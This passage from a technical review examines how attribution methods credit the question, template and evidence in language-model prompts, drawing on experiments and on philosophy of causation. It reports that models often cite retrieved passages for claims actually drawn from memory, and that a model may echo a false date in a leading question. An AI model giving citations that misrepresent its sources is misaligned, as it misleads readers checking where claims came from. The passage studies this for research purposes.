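Earlier evidence on template words comes from few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples before a new case. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, used prompts with an instruction and four examples. A news-classification prompt, for instance, puts "Article:" before each text and "Answer:" before its category.

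The researchers sorted the tokens in the examples into three types. Template tokens are the repeated labels and line breaks, stop-word tokens are punctuation and small connecting words, and content tokens are the rest of the example texts. The model first read the whole prompt. Then the researchers blocked the new case from attending to one type of token and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. They never blocked the instruction or the examples' correct answers.

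The table gives average accuracy over six classification datasets and the loss from masking each type.

| Model | Accuracy with full prompt | Content masked | Stop words masked | Template masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
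| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

Masking the template tokens lowered accuracy by 23 to 34 percentage points, while masking the content tokens lowered it by less than 4, even though the prompts contain far more content tokens. But the model read the full prompt before the masking began, so the template tokens could already have absorbed information from the content. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues deleted the content tokens from the prompt altogether. Llama 33B's accuracy fell to 70.4%, compared with 80.1% when the tokens were only masked, and the first-generation Llama 7B's fell to 54.9%, compared with 72.8%. Some of the template's apparent importance in the masking test therefore comes from the example texts.

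Deleting the template tokens from both the examples and the new case reduced accuracy to 0% for every model size and dataset. Two of the datasets have only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving the expected labels. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the prompt no longer containing a cue to produce a label. Restoring only the last token of the prompt returned accuracy to its original level. The format line has a similar role in the Cassini prompt.

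The researchers then tested whether the meaning of the labels matters. They swapped "Article:" and "Answer:", replaced each with a random string that stayed the same throughout the prompt, or replaced every occurrence with a different random string.

| Model | Normal labels | Swapped | Same random strings | Changing random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
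| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

With consistent nonsense labels, three of the four models kept 49–68% accuracy, compared with zero when the labels were removed. For those models, much of the damage from deletion comes from losing a marker in that position, regardless of its wording. The fourth, Llama 7B, depended strongly on the actual words. Changing the nonsense labels from one example to the next lowered average accuracy for all four models, so repetition also helps.

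The masking result looks much weaker on a newer model. In later tests on Gemma 3 4B, average accuracy over three of the datasets was 81.4% with the template masked and 85.6% with the content masked, a gap of about 4 points. On the same three datasets, Llama 33B scored 32.2% and 84.6%, a gap of 52 points. Results from one small model can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to apply the older figures to current systems.

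Every version kept the instruction, so none of these experiments can show how much credit an instruction or question would get. They also measured accuracy over hundreds of cases, whereas attribution explains one response.

### What a chat template does to the output

Chat templates are another kind of structural text. They wrap each message in special tokens and role labels, in the format the model saw in training. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured how these templates affect the variety of a model's responses. They compared the full template with the bare instruction on nine tasks, using five models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

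Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations. On one set of story completions, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B's diversity score from 0.19 to 0.38. This score is the average distance in meaning between two responses to the same prompt. Requests for random news produced mostly science stories with the template, but also sport, health and politics stories without it.

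Two intermediate formats helped locate the cause. One kept the layout but replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, and the other kept only plain-text labels for the user and the assistant. Both gave less variety than the bare instruction. The full template also reduced the entropy of the first few tokens, meaning the model concentrated its probability on fewer ways to begin.

A chat template can therefore make some responses much more likely than others without adding any facts. If the original response is one of the likelier ones, removing the template will lower its log-probability even with the question and evidence intact. Yun and colleagues did not score individual parts of the prompt, so their results support this mechanism but don't measure the template's share of the credit.

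### Where the model attends

Attention weights favor the question even more heavily than the removal experiments do. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions about videos and traced each response token to the prompt position with the highest attention weight, averaged over the last third of the network's layers. About 98% of the tokens were traced to the question text.

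This result measures attention, not what would happen if the question were missing. It also doesn't mean that the question received 98% of the attention. One second of video is spread over hundreds of positions, while a word of the question occupies one or a few. For example, if a second of video has 300 positions with 0.1% of the attention each, and one word of the question has 2%, the video gets 30% in total. The word still ranks higher because no single video position comes close to 2%.

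When Yan and colleagues used this kind of counting to rank only the seconds of video, its agreement with the parts people had marked as evidence was at chance level in every layer (0.50–0.52, where 0.5 is random). Adding up all the attention on each second raised the score to 0.60. Their own method uses these sums and never scores the question, the answer options or the template. The 98% figure resembles structural dominance, but part of it comes from how text and video are divided into positions.

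### Large effects from other words

Deleting an ordinary word can have as large an effect as deleting a template. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities and asks for a conclusion. The researchers deleted one token at a time from several questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2.

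On one question, the model was right in every run with the full text, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy to about 0%. The word is part of a variable's name. It doesn't set the task or the format, and a person could solve the problem without it. Since there are only two possible answers, the model was now giving the wrong one almost every time.

A second question, nearly identical apart from its variable names, started at only 8% accuracy, and many single deletions raised that to almost 100%. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often one word has such an effect. But each version was run 100 times, so random variation between samples can't explain swings this large.

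Removing the evidence, by contrast, often had little effect. Clarke and colleagues tested five leading models on the wider set of questions. When they removed the background conditions and the description of which variables affect which, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell further when they removed all the probabilities supplied in the question. Across this and two milder removals, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing, even though none of the altered questions contained enough information to calculate the answer.

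Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned patterns in the way CLadder writes its questions. A simple classifier trained only on surface features of the text reached 87% accuracy, about the same as current language models. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different source, the leading models scored close to 50%. If so, removing the evidence has little effect because the models hardly use it, and the attribution method need not be assigning the evidence's credit to question or template words.

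## Does a large removal effect mean that a part informed the answer?

A unit can have a large removal effect without supplying any of the answer's content. Removing it tests whether the model would still give the same answer, and the unit is removable if the original answer stays likely without it. Its informational contribution is how much the answer's content depends on the unit's content when the task and format stay the same.

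Leave-one-out measures removability, and a unit is more removable when removing it has a smaller effect. Measuring informational contribution requires changing the unit instead, for example by replacing "1997" with "1979" in the Cassini passage and checking whether the answer becomes 1979. The Cassini prompt can illustrate all four combinations of removability and informational contribution.

| Unit | If it is missing | If its content changes | Removable? | Informative? |
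|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with a date the model doesn't know | The model can't give the year | The model gives the new year | No | Yes |
| Passage with a date the model remembers | The model still gives 1997 | The model usually gives the new year | Yes | Yes |
| The label "Answer:" | The model may not answer at all | "Reply:" leads to the same year | No | No |
| A sentence about Saturn's rings | The model still gives 1997 | The model still gives 1997 | Yes | No |

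Leave-one-out gives a score near zero to a passage that repeats a date the model learned in training, even if the model would have answered with a different date had the passage stated one. Adding a second copy of the passage also brings the first copy's score close to zero. To show that the copies inform the answer, a researcher has to change the date in both, because changing only one shows which of two conflicting dates the model uses.

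In the few-shot experiments by Bai and colleagues, most of the models needed a label where "Answer:" appears, but its wording mattered much less than its presence.

Lewis's *Causation* (1973) describes both kinds of dependence. A working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure in the first sense, because each pressure within a range would give a different reading. One event depends on another in the second, simpler sense if it would not have occurred without the other. Changing a unit's content tests for the first kind of dependence, and removing the unit tests for the second. The label "Answer:" is like the barometer's needle, which is necessary for a reading but doesn't determine what the reading is.

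### The question selects the fact

The question sets the task, but it also contributes some information to the answer. Suppose the passage reads "Voyager 1 was launched in 1977 and Cassini in 1997." The question "When was the Cassini launched?" contains no date, but it determines which of the passage's two dates is the answer. Replacing "the Cassini" with "Voyager 1" changes the answer to 1977, although the task is still to give a launch year and the format is the same.

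But it is small compared with the question's removal effect. Picking out one of two equally likely launches raises its log-probability by only log 2, or 0.7 nats, and picking out one of ten raises it by 2.3 nats. In the earlier worked example, removing the question lowered the answer's log-probability by 14 nats.

The size of the contribution also depends on which alternative wordings one considers, and so does any score that averages over them. Rewording the question as "In what year did Cassini launch?" should not change the answer, while asking about another spacecraft changes the year. Some questions also contain evidence. For example, "Which planet did Cassini, launched in 1997, explore?" supplies a date that the model could repeat.

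### Causes and background conditions

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem. A match will not light without oxygen, but most people would say that striking it caused the flame and would treat the oxygen as a background condition. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré made this point about house fires, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*. They observed that lawyers, historians and ordinary people say a short-circuit or a dropped cigarette caused the fire, and refuse to say the oxygen did.

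Hart and Honoré thought that two contrasts guide this choice. People pick out abnormal circumstances over normal ones, and free, deliberate actions over everything else. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that the distinction is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that recent experimental psychology supports both contrasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia article, however, suggests that the first contrast may be too vague to provide a real basis for the distinction.

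These contrasts separate the label "Answer:" from the evidence, but they don't rank the question below the evidence. The label is the same in every prompt, like the oxygen. The question changes from prompt to prompt and a person chose it deliberately, so by these criteria it qualifies as a cause at least as well as a passage that software retrieved automatically.

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) makes the choice of cause depend on the inquiry. Many factors can meet his initial definition. For example, a short-circuit that causes a fire is an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together are enough for the fire. The set also includes flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler, and the fire could have started in another way. The question, the passage and the label all meet this definition when removing any one of them would change the answer.

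Mackie adds that a causal claim is relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause has to make the difference. In one of his examples, a man who was exposed to radiation has skin cancer. The radiation can be the cause if we ask why he developed the disease now and not earlier, but it can't be if we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, because all of them were exposed.

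The same prompt can therefore have different causes for different inquiries:

- Why did the model answer "1997" here, when it answered "1979" to the same question with another passage? The question is part of the field, and the passage made the difference.
- Why did the model give a date here, when it summarised the same passage in another run? The passage is part of the field, and the question made the difference.

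In attribution software, the list of eligible units determines this choice. Eligible units are possible causes, and units that stay fixed in every run belong to the field. Mackie considers it generally arbitrary which group a feature is put in, but a feature can't be both a possible cause and part of the field.

Lewis takes the opposite approach. He sets aside what he calls the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one cause, and asks only what makes something one of the causes. An event is a cause if it happened and the effect would not have occurred without it. On this view, the question is a cause of the answer whatever anyone is investigating, and so is the label if the answer depends on it.

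Lewis's analysis supports treating the question as a cause, but it doesn't rank causes, so it doesn't support reading the question's higher score as a higher degree of causation. His analysis also assumes determinism, whereas a removal usually makes an answer less likely without ruling it out. A removal effect of zero doesn't prove that a unit was not a cause, because Lewis allows an event to be a cause even if the effect would have happened anyway, provided that a chain of events, each dependent on the one before, connects them.

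Mackie discusses a harder case, in which two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Neither bullet was necessary for his death, and people hesitate to say that either one caused it. Two copies of the Cassini passage are a similar case. Mackie thinks the ordinary concept of cause doesn't settle such cases, so people are free to adopt a rule that counts both. The Shapley value is one such rule, since it gives each copy half the credit.

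The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lewis's account determines whether the question is among the causes, and Mackie's determines which cause is relevant to an inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reconciliation, in which people's choice of causes can look capricious but becomes predictable once we know what they are investigating.

### Accepting the high score

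For someone debugging a prompt, a high score for structural text can be the right result. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that highlights the parts of a prompt that most influence a chosen part of the output. The tool uses gradients rather than removals, but the case for scoring the whole prompt is the same.

In their example, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes. The prompt contains three solved examples, followed by the customer's tastes and a dish from the menu. For a customer who can't eat eggs, the model suggests trying a quiche. The tool highlights a line in the second solved example, which correctly notes that an onion soup contains onions, an ingredient the customer in that example dislikes. The next line reads "You have to try it", probably because of a copying mistake. The developer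 corrects that line and runs the test again.

If the tool had scored only the customer's tastes and the dish, it could not have pointed to this mistake. When the developer later adds a rule that recommendations must be clear about dietary restrictions, the model answers that the dish is unsuitable, and the rule gets one of the highest scores. Here the rule's high score is a sign that it is working. Tenney and colleagues present these examples as illustrations, not as a measurement of how often the tool finds faults.

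Zeng and colleagues' self-prediction test defines the correct answer as the part with the largest removal effect, whether or not that part is structural.

Still, most developers already know that a prompt works badly without its question. A large score is more useful when it belongs to an unexpected structural unit, such as a faulty example. Even then, the largest effect may not mark the source of the problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) studies failures of AI agents by redoing one step of a run and everything after it. Redoing an irrelevant early step can change the outcome because it also redoes the later step that decided the outcome. The paper concludes that "magnitude alone cannot localize the cause" and instead chooses the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero.

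The question's high score distracts someone who is checking sources. A reader of "Cassini was launched in 1997" already knows the question and wants to know whether the passage supplied the year. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* discusses software that rejects an application and then lists changes that would have led to acceptance. It argues that such explanations are often under-specified rather than false, because they must also address what could have been different, why it would have mattered and for whom. The question's high score is under-specified in the same way. It correctly measures the effect of removing the question, but it doesn't show where the content came from.

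### Finding out where a claim came from

A passage's removal effect can also be misleading, so the source checker can't solve the problem by ignoring the question's score. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether removal effects can show if a claim came from a retrieved passage or from the model's memory.

To test this, the researchers needed to determine where a claim came from without using an attribution score. They gave models 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and asked for answers with citations. They looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. Then they replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, they labelled the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original value, they labelled the claim as coming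 from memory. They discarded answers that contained neither value, and questions that contained the original value, since the model could have read it there.

For example, when altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is false, but it shows that the passages determined the year. When the passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, the same model answered that the empire began in 1037, but still cited two of the passages.

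Abbas and colleagues used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could label came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, so a citation was almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

The labels depend on how the researchers change the passages. At first they left the titles unedited, so the models could still read the original value. Correcting this reduced the memory rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the original, but 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures how strongly a model resists implausible evidence. As a check, three people judged a sample of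 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority view matched 83% of the labels.

The researchers then used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well different attribution scores separated the two groups. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more likely to be from memory than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

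| Score | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, removing one passage at a time | 6 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Removing all the passages, scoring the sentence | 6 | 0.619–0.751 |
| ContextCite with 64 random removals | Qwen2.5 7B only | 0.507 |
| Removing all the passages, scoring only the disputed value | 6 | 0.697–0.877 |

Leave-one-out was slightly better than guessing. It reached 0.541 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and ContextCite did no better there despite using many more runs. ContextCite's 95% interval was 0.413–0.605, which includes chance. That test had only 35 claims from memory, so it can't rule out a modest ability to separate the groups.

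Abbas and colleagues believe that deletion tests something other than what a source checker wants to know. Removing a passage withdraws support from every possible year, whereas changing it makes the model choose between two years. If another passage or the model's memory can supply the same year, deletion has little effect, even when the claim came from the deleted passage.

Their best results suggest that deletion is only part of the problem, because the scores behind them also compare the model's output with and without the passages. But these scores cover only the disputed value, not the dozen or so tokens of the sentence. This narrower score had a higher AUROC than both leave-one-out and the sentence-level score on all six models.

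Even so, it mostly detects what the model had already learned, as the counts for the 7-billion-parameter model show most clearly. If we treat all the passages as a single unit, these counts also correspond to the four combinations of removability and informational contribution.

| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Model could give the value without any passages | 191 | 29 |
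| Model could not | 199 | 6 |

When the model could not give the value without the passages, it followed the edited version in 199 of 205 cases, or 97%. A large effect from removing all the evidence is therefore a good sign that the evidence informed the answer, although the rate across all claims was already 92%. A small effect is a weak sign that the evidence did not inform the answer. When the model could give the value without the passages, it still followed the edited version in 191 of 220 cases, or 87%, so a source checker who attributed all of those claims to memory would usually be wrong.

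The test also can't show which source the model relied on before the edit in the 191 cases, because the passages and the model's memory then contained the same value, as in Mackie's case of the two bullets. The edit shows only which source prevails when they disagree.

These scores are also too inaccurate to flag suspect citations. Even for the model where flagging worked best, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most of the warnings would have been false.

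Checking whether the passages support the claim did not help either. A standard model for judging whether one text implies another had AUROCs of 0.452 to 0.553. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, which is plausible for ordinary passages. More generally, support can't establish where an answer came from. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the texts that support an answer would be the same if another model had written it.

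However, this explanation doesn't fit one of the paper's own tests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the checker scored claims against the edited passages that the model had cited. None of those passages contained the value in the claims from memory, yet the checker gave these claims more support on average than claims from the passages (0.329 compared with 0.214). In this test, the checker apparently failed to detect that the numbers were different.

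### Depending on the wrong evidence

An answer can also depend strongly on evidence that does not contain the relevant fact. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. The agent retrieves some frames, a vision model describes them in text, and the agent uses the description to choose an answer.

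The researchers scrambled the content of the retrieved frames but kept their number, order, timing and size. This preserved the structure of the input while removing most of its information. Scrambling changed the answer in 64% of runs, but rerunning the same process with intact frames also changed it in 35%. The effect of losing the content is therefore the difference, 29 percentage points, which is less than half of what counting every changed answer would suggest.

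For each question, they also compared this difference with annotations marking the part of the video that contains the answer. It barely predicted whether the agent had retrieved any of that part (AUROC 0.532, 95% interval 0.499–0.566). Among correct answers based only on frames outside the marked part, scrambling still raised the rate of changed answers by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 45.3 points when the frames overlapped it.

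This supports the distinction only in part. The annotations may miss other frames that contain the answer, in which case some of the apparently wrong evidence was sufficient. Scrambling also removes information without supplying an alternative, so it can show that an answer depends on the frames, but not that the model would give a different answer if the frames supported one. The "repairability" in the paper's title is the separate question of whether asking a second model to reconsider the answer improves it.

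## Should the question and template be scored at all?

For someone checking sources, the simplest correction is to stop scoring the question and the template. Both stay in the prompt in every run, and only the context units receive scores. This is the most common correction, although ContextCite, for example, treats it as part of the task definition.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to prompts laid out much like the Cassini one. Each prompt has the label "Context:" and a passage, then "Question:" and a question, and ends with "Answer:". The model writes a short answer, and the software scores only the passage, first by sentence and then by word within the top-scoring sentence.

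In the three-unit Cassini example, the leave-one-out scores were 14 nats for the question, 8 for the format line and 3 for the passage. If only the passage is eligible for scoring, its score is still 3, because leave-one-out compares the full prompt with the prompt that lacks the passage, and neither has changed. Removing the question would still give a score of 14, but the software no longer measures it. Excluding the question and format line does change the ranking. With ten retrieved passages, each is now ranked only against the other nine, which is the comparison a source checker wants.

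The passage's Shapley value, by contrast, falls from 5.67 to 3 when the question and format line are always present. The higher figure includes orders in which the passage is added before the question and partly substitutes for it, and those orders no longer occur. Both parts need to be fixed, because if only one is, the other still scores higher than the passage. With only the format line fixed, the question gets 19 and the passage 8, and with only the question fixed, the format line gets 8 and the passage 3.

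So computing every score and then hiding the structural ones is not always the same as keeping those units fixed.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until we state the question they are used to answer. Nguyen proposes stating it in a "contract" with five elements, abbreviated SCOPE.

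| Element | What it specifies | In the Cassini example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The quantity to explain | The log-probability of the response |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The question, the format line and the response |
| Output | The part of the output to explain | "Cassini was launched in 1997." |
| Process | How the model generates | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The passage |

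Nguyen focuses mainly on the words a model has already generated, which become inputs for the next word. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely next. If those words stay fixed, the credit concentrates on "black". Both results are correct, but the first doesn't show that the prompt was unimportant. Nguyen calls that misreading the "self-attribution fallacy". Reading the question's high score as evidence about the passage is a similar mistake.

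To measure how much eligibility matters, Nguyen gave 120 factual questions to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and used Integrated Gradients to explain its answers of up to 16 tokens. This method replaces the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, with zeros. It then moves them back to their real values in small steps and adds up the gradients of the output score along the way, rather than removing units one by one. With every token eligible, the credit, ignoring signs, was divided as follows.

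| Part of the input | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Answer tokens already generated | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

These figures show that a template can get more credit than the question itself. The prompts contained no passages, so the figures can't show how a question's credit compares with that of evidence.

Much of the template's share went to the first token, a special marker for the beginning of the text that acts as an "attention sink". The weights in each part of the attention mechanism must add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful. Models learn to put the surplus weight on the first token because every later position can attend to it. The marker therefore gets a lot of credit without carrying any content, so a source checker can make it ineligible without losing anything.

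Nguyen then made the generated tokens ineligible by keeping their real embeddings throughout. As with the Shapley value, keeping one part fixed changed the scores of the others, which reordered the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 means an identical order, and the two top-five lists had fewer than three tokens in common on average.

This supports the general principle, but the size of the change may not carry over to removal methods or to prompts with a fixed question. The exact percentages are also uncertain. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the total change in the output score, but in a test on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was between 47% and 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps. The main cause was that OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and its selection can switch abruptly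 along the integration path. The ranking of the tokens was more reliable. For 91% of the answer tokens tested, removing the highest-ranked tokens did more damage than removing tokens in random order.

The contract doesn't specify which units should be eligible; that depends on the purpose of the explanation. Nguyen also found that changing the output score changes how the tokens rank.

### What current methods leave out

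Most current methods for tracing sources exclude the template, but they differ on the question.

Unlike ContextCite, MExGen lets the user decide whether to score the question and template. Its creators, Monteiro Paes and colleagues, note that template text such as "Context:" is usually of no interest and that the user may also exclude the question.

DeltaTrace lets the user choose tokens from the context or the question and gives every other prompt token a score of zero. Liang and colleagues show why someone might include the question with a passage that names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The question is about "the author of the play", and this wording determines which name is relevant. They want the attribution to reflect both the names in the passage and the wording of the question.

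In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) study "System One" models, which are language models adapted to choose from a list of answers without writing text. They train a linear model to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights, which lets them rank the evidence in the same forward pass that produces the answer. To create the training scores, they delete parts of the document and keep the question and answer options unchanged.

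OmniTrace, which also uses attention weights, excludes all structural text. Yan and colleagues also compare each source only with others of the same kind, such as images with images, because attention to different kinds of input is on different scales.

The joint test in *Tracing the Evidence*, which ranks parts of the image and the text together, shows the problem that the restriction avoids. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two existing attribution methods ranked no part of the picture among their top ten tokens. Many of those tokens were answer letters, punctuation and words from the question.

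| Method | Can receive credit | Receives no credit |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Parts of the context, usually sentences | Question and template |
| MExGen | Units the user selects | Usually the template, and optionally the question |
| DeltaTrace | Context or question tokens the user selects | The rest of the prompt |
| Jevidence | Sentences, table rows and headings in the document | Question, answer options and template |
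| OmniTrace | Passages, images, and seconds of audio or video | System prompt, question, answer options and template |
| *Tracing the Evidence*, image only | Parts of the image | All text |
| *Tracing the Evidence*, joint | Parts of the image and the user's text | Chat template |

Scores from these methods are therefore not directly comparable. If a passage gets 40% of the credit under ContextCite, that credit is divided only among parts of the context, while 40% under DeltaTrace may be a share of a total that also includes the question's credit.

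### Missing a leading question

If the question isn't scored, the method can't show that the answer came from it. Suppose a user asks "Cassini was launched in 1979, wasn't it?" and the model agrees, although the passage gives 1997. The wrong year came from the question. A method that scores only the passage would probably give the passage a negative score, because the passage makes "1979" less likely. A careful reader might see from this that something is wrong, but wouldn't be able to tell where the error came from.

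Instructions have the same problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ContextCite to find malicious instructions planted in retrieved text, which works because the planted text is part of the context. ContextCite could not assign any credit to the same instruction in a fixed system prompt, and it would also miss the faulty solved example behind the quiche recommendation.

The boundary between scored and fixed text can fall within a labeled part of the prompt. In the Cassini case, the researcher could score "1979" and keep the rest of the question fixed. This would test the suspicious claim without removing the request for an answer, but the researcher would need to know in advance which part of the question to suspect.

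### Scores for one question only

Even when the question gets no score, it affects the score of every passage. "In 1997" should get most of the credit if the user asks when Cassini was launched, but "Saturn" should get it if the user asks where Cassini was going. A low score means that a sentence had little measured effect on this answer to this question. The sentence may still be essential for answering another question.

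Cheng and colleagues show how sensitive leave-one-out can be to the wording. They asked a model whether proposed answers to 550 questions about financial reports were correct. They tested each question with the correct value, a wrong value and just the letter "x" as the proposed answer, and kept the report and the evidence marked by human annotators the same. Leave-one-out ranked a marked piece of evidence first much less often with the wrong value or the "x" than with the correct value, and in some cases the rate fell by 60% or more.

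Fixing the question can't prevent this, because the question was already fixed in every removal run. This is likely because the correct reply changes from "yes" to "no". Deleting the table row that confirms a correct value makes "yes" less likely, but deleting the row that contradicts a wrong value still leaves that value unsupported, so the model can keep answering "no".

Cheng and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a weakness because they want to find the evidence a person would need to answer the question. But the lower score may be correct for someone who wants to know what affected the model's reply. If the model would output "no" with or without the row, removing the row has little effect.

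### Weak evidence with a large share

Restricting the eligible units creates another problem when software converts the scores to percentages. The Cassini passage gets 12% (3 of 25 nats) when all three units are scored, but it would get 100% as the only eligible unit, even if its score were 0.003 nats.

The same thing happens with several pieces of evidence. The following invented scores are for two sentences, A and B, in two different prompts.

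| | Score of A | Score of B | Share of A | Response probability without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0.03 | 0.01 | 75% | 97% of the original |
| Strong evidence | 3 | 1 | 75% | 5% of the original |

A gets three-quarters of the credit in both prompts, even though removing it barely changes the likelihood of the response in the first prompt and makes the response about twenty times less likely in the second.

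Negative scores make shares even harder to interpret. If A scores 1 and B scores −0.9, the total is 0.1, so A's share is 1,000%. Setting negative scores to zero gives A a share of 100% and hides that B almost cancels it. Liang and colleagues do this for one of their evaluation measures, but DeltaTrace's main output keeps the signs and reports scores in nats, so readers can see the direction and size of each effect.

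OmniTrace labels a source for a sentence only if the source's score is at least 1.5 times the average of the other sources of the same kind. If the scores are nearly equal, no source gets a label, which is better than always labeling the highest-scoring one. But the rule uses only relative scores, so a passage with 0.3% of the model's attention would still get a label if the other passages averaged 0.1%.

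A simple fix is to report each sentence's raw effect beside its share of the evidence credit, along with the effect of removing all the evidence together. In the weak case, readers would then see that sentence A gets 75% of the evidence credit, but that the response keeps 97% of its probability when that sentence is removed. Removing all the evidence together also captures the effect of repeated facts, which single removals miss.

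Some researchers instead require a minimum effect, such as ContextCite's twofold change in probability. When Cheng and colleagues tune their method, they use only questions where removing some unit lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 meets only Cheng and colleagues' cutoff, while a fall from 0.06 to 0.02 meets only ContextCite's. Reporting the probability before and after removal lets readers apply their own cutoff.

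The raw effect also gives some indication of how far to trust a ranking. Cheng and colleagues grouped 3,279 questions by what happened when they removed the evidence marked by annotators. In the group where removing a single marked unit lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, leave-one-out found marked evidence almost as often as their own method, trailing by 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points on the two models they examined. In the other groups, it trailed by 20–30 points on one model and 34–42 points on the other.

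Part of this contrast follows from how the questions are grouped, because the first group consists of questions where leave-one-out gives marked evidence a sizeable score. The other groups include questions with repeated evidence and questions the model can answer without the document. For these questions, the top-ranked sentence may lead by a margin too small to indicate much about where the answer came from.

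### Separate groups

Another option is to score the structural units too, but group them separately from the evidence. The simplest version computes leave-one-out for every unit and shows each group in its own list. A reader can then compare passages without the question dominating the list, and can still notice an instruction with an unexpectedly large effect.

*Tracing the Evidence* offers a way to measure the groups themselves, using the image and the text as its two groups. It masks each group separately and then both together, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. The same calculation works for evidence and structure. Let $D_E$ be the fall without the evidence, $D_S$ the fall without the structural units and $D_{ES}$ the fall without either. The Shapley values of the two groups are then

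$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_E + D_{ES} - D_S), \qquad \phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_S + D_{ES} - D_E)$$

For the Cassini prompt, $D_E$ is 3, $D_S$ is 23 and $D_{ES}$ is 29, so the evidence gets 4.5 nats and the structural units get 24.5. Computing these scores takes four model runs, including the one with the full prompt, however many units each group contains.

The paper uses the result to put image and text scores on a common scale. It multiplies all the image scores by the same factor so that the image and text totals match their group values. This keeps the order within the image but can move parts of the image above words in the joint ranking. In the example with the two dogs, the full method placed seven parts of the image among the top ten tokens.

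Rescaling improved the joint rankings slightly on average. The paper tested these rankings by restoring or removing the highest-ranked tokens first. Rescaling raised the restoration score from 0.602 to 0.610 (higher is better) and lowered the removal score from 0.200 to 0.187 (lower is better). The image-only results were identical because rescaling did not change how the image tokens ranked against each other.

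For checking sources, separate rankings for the two groups, reported with each group's total, are more useful than one merged ranking. Merging them would make the evidence compete again with the structural group, which has 24.5 of the 29 nats in the Cassini example. The structural total combines everything the question and format line do, from requesting a date to naming the spacecraft, so it doesn't measure how much information they contributed.

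Some units are also hard to assign to a group. A solved example in a few-shot prompt sets the format, but it may also contain a fact that the model copies. Splitting the example into its labels and its content would put most of the format in one group and most of the facts in the other. If the example can't be split, scoring it once in each group would show whether the ranking of the evidence depends on where the example is placed.

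## Does replacing words instead of deleting them help?

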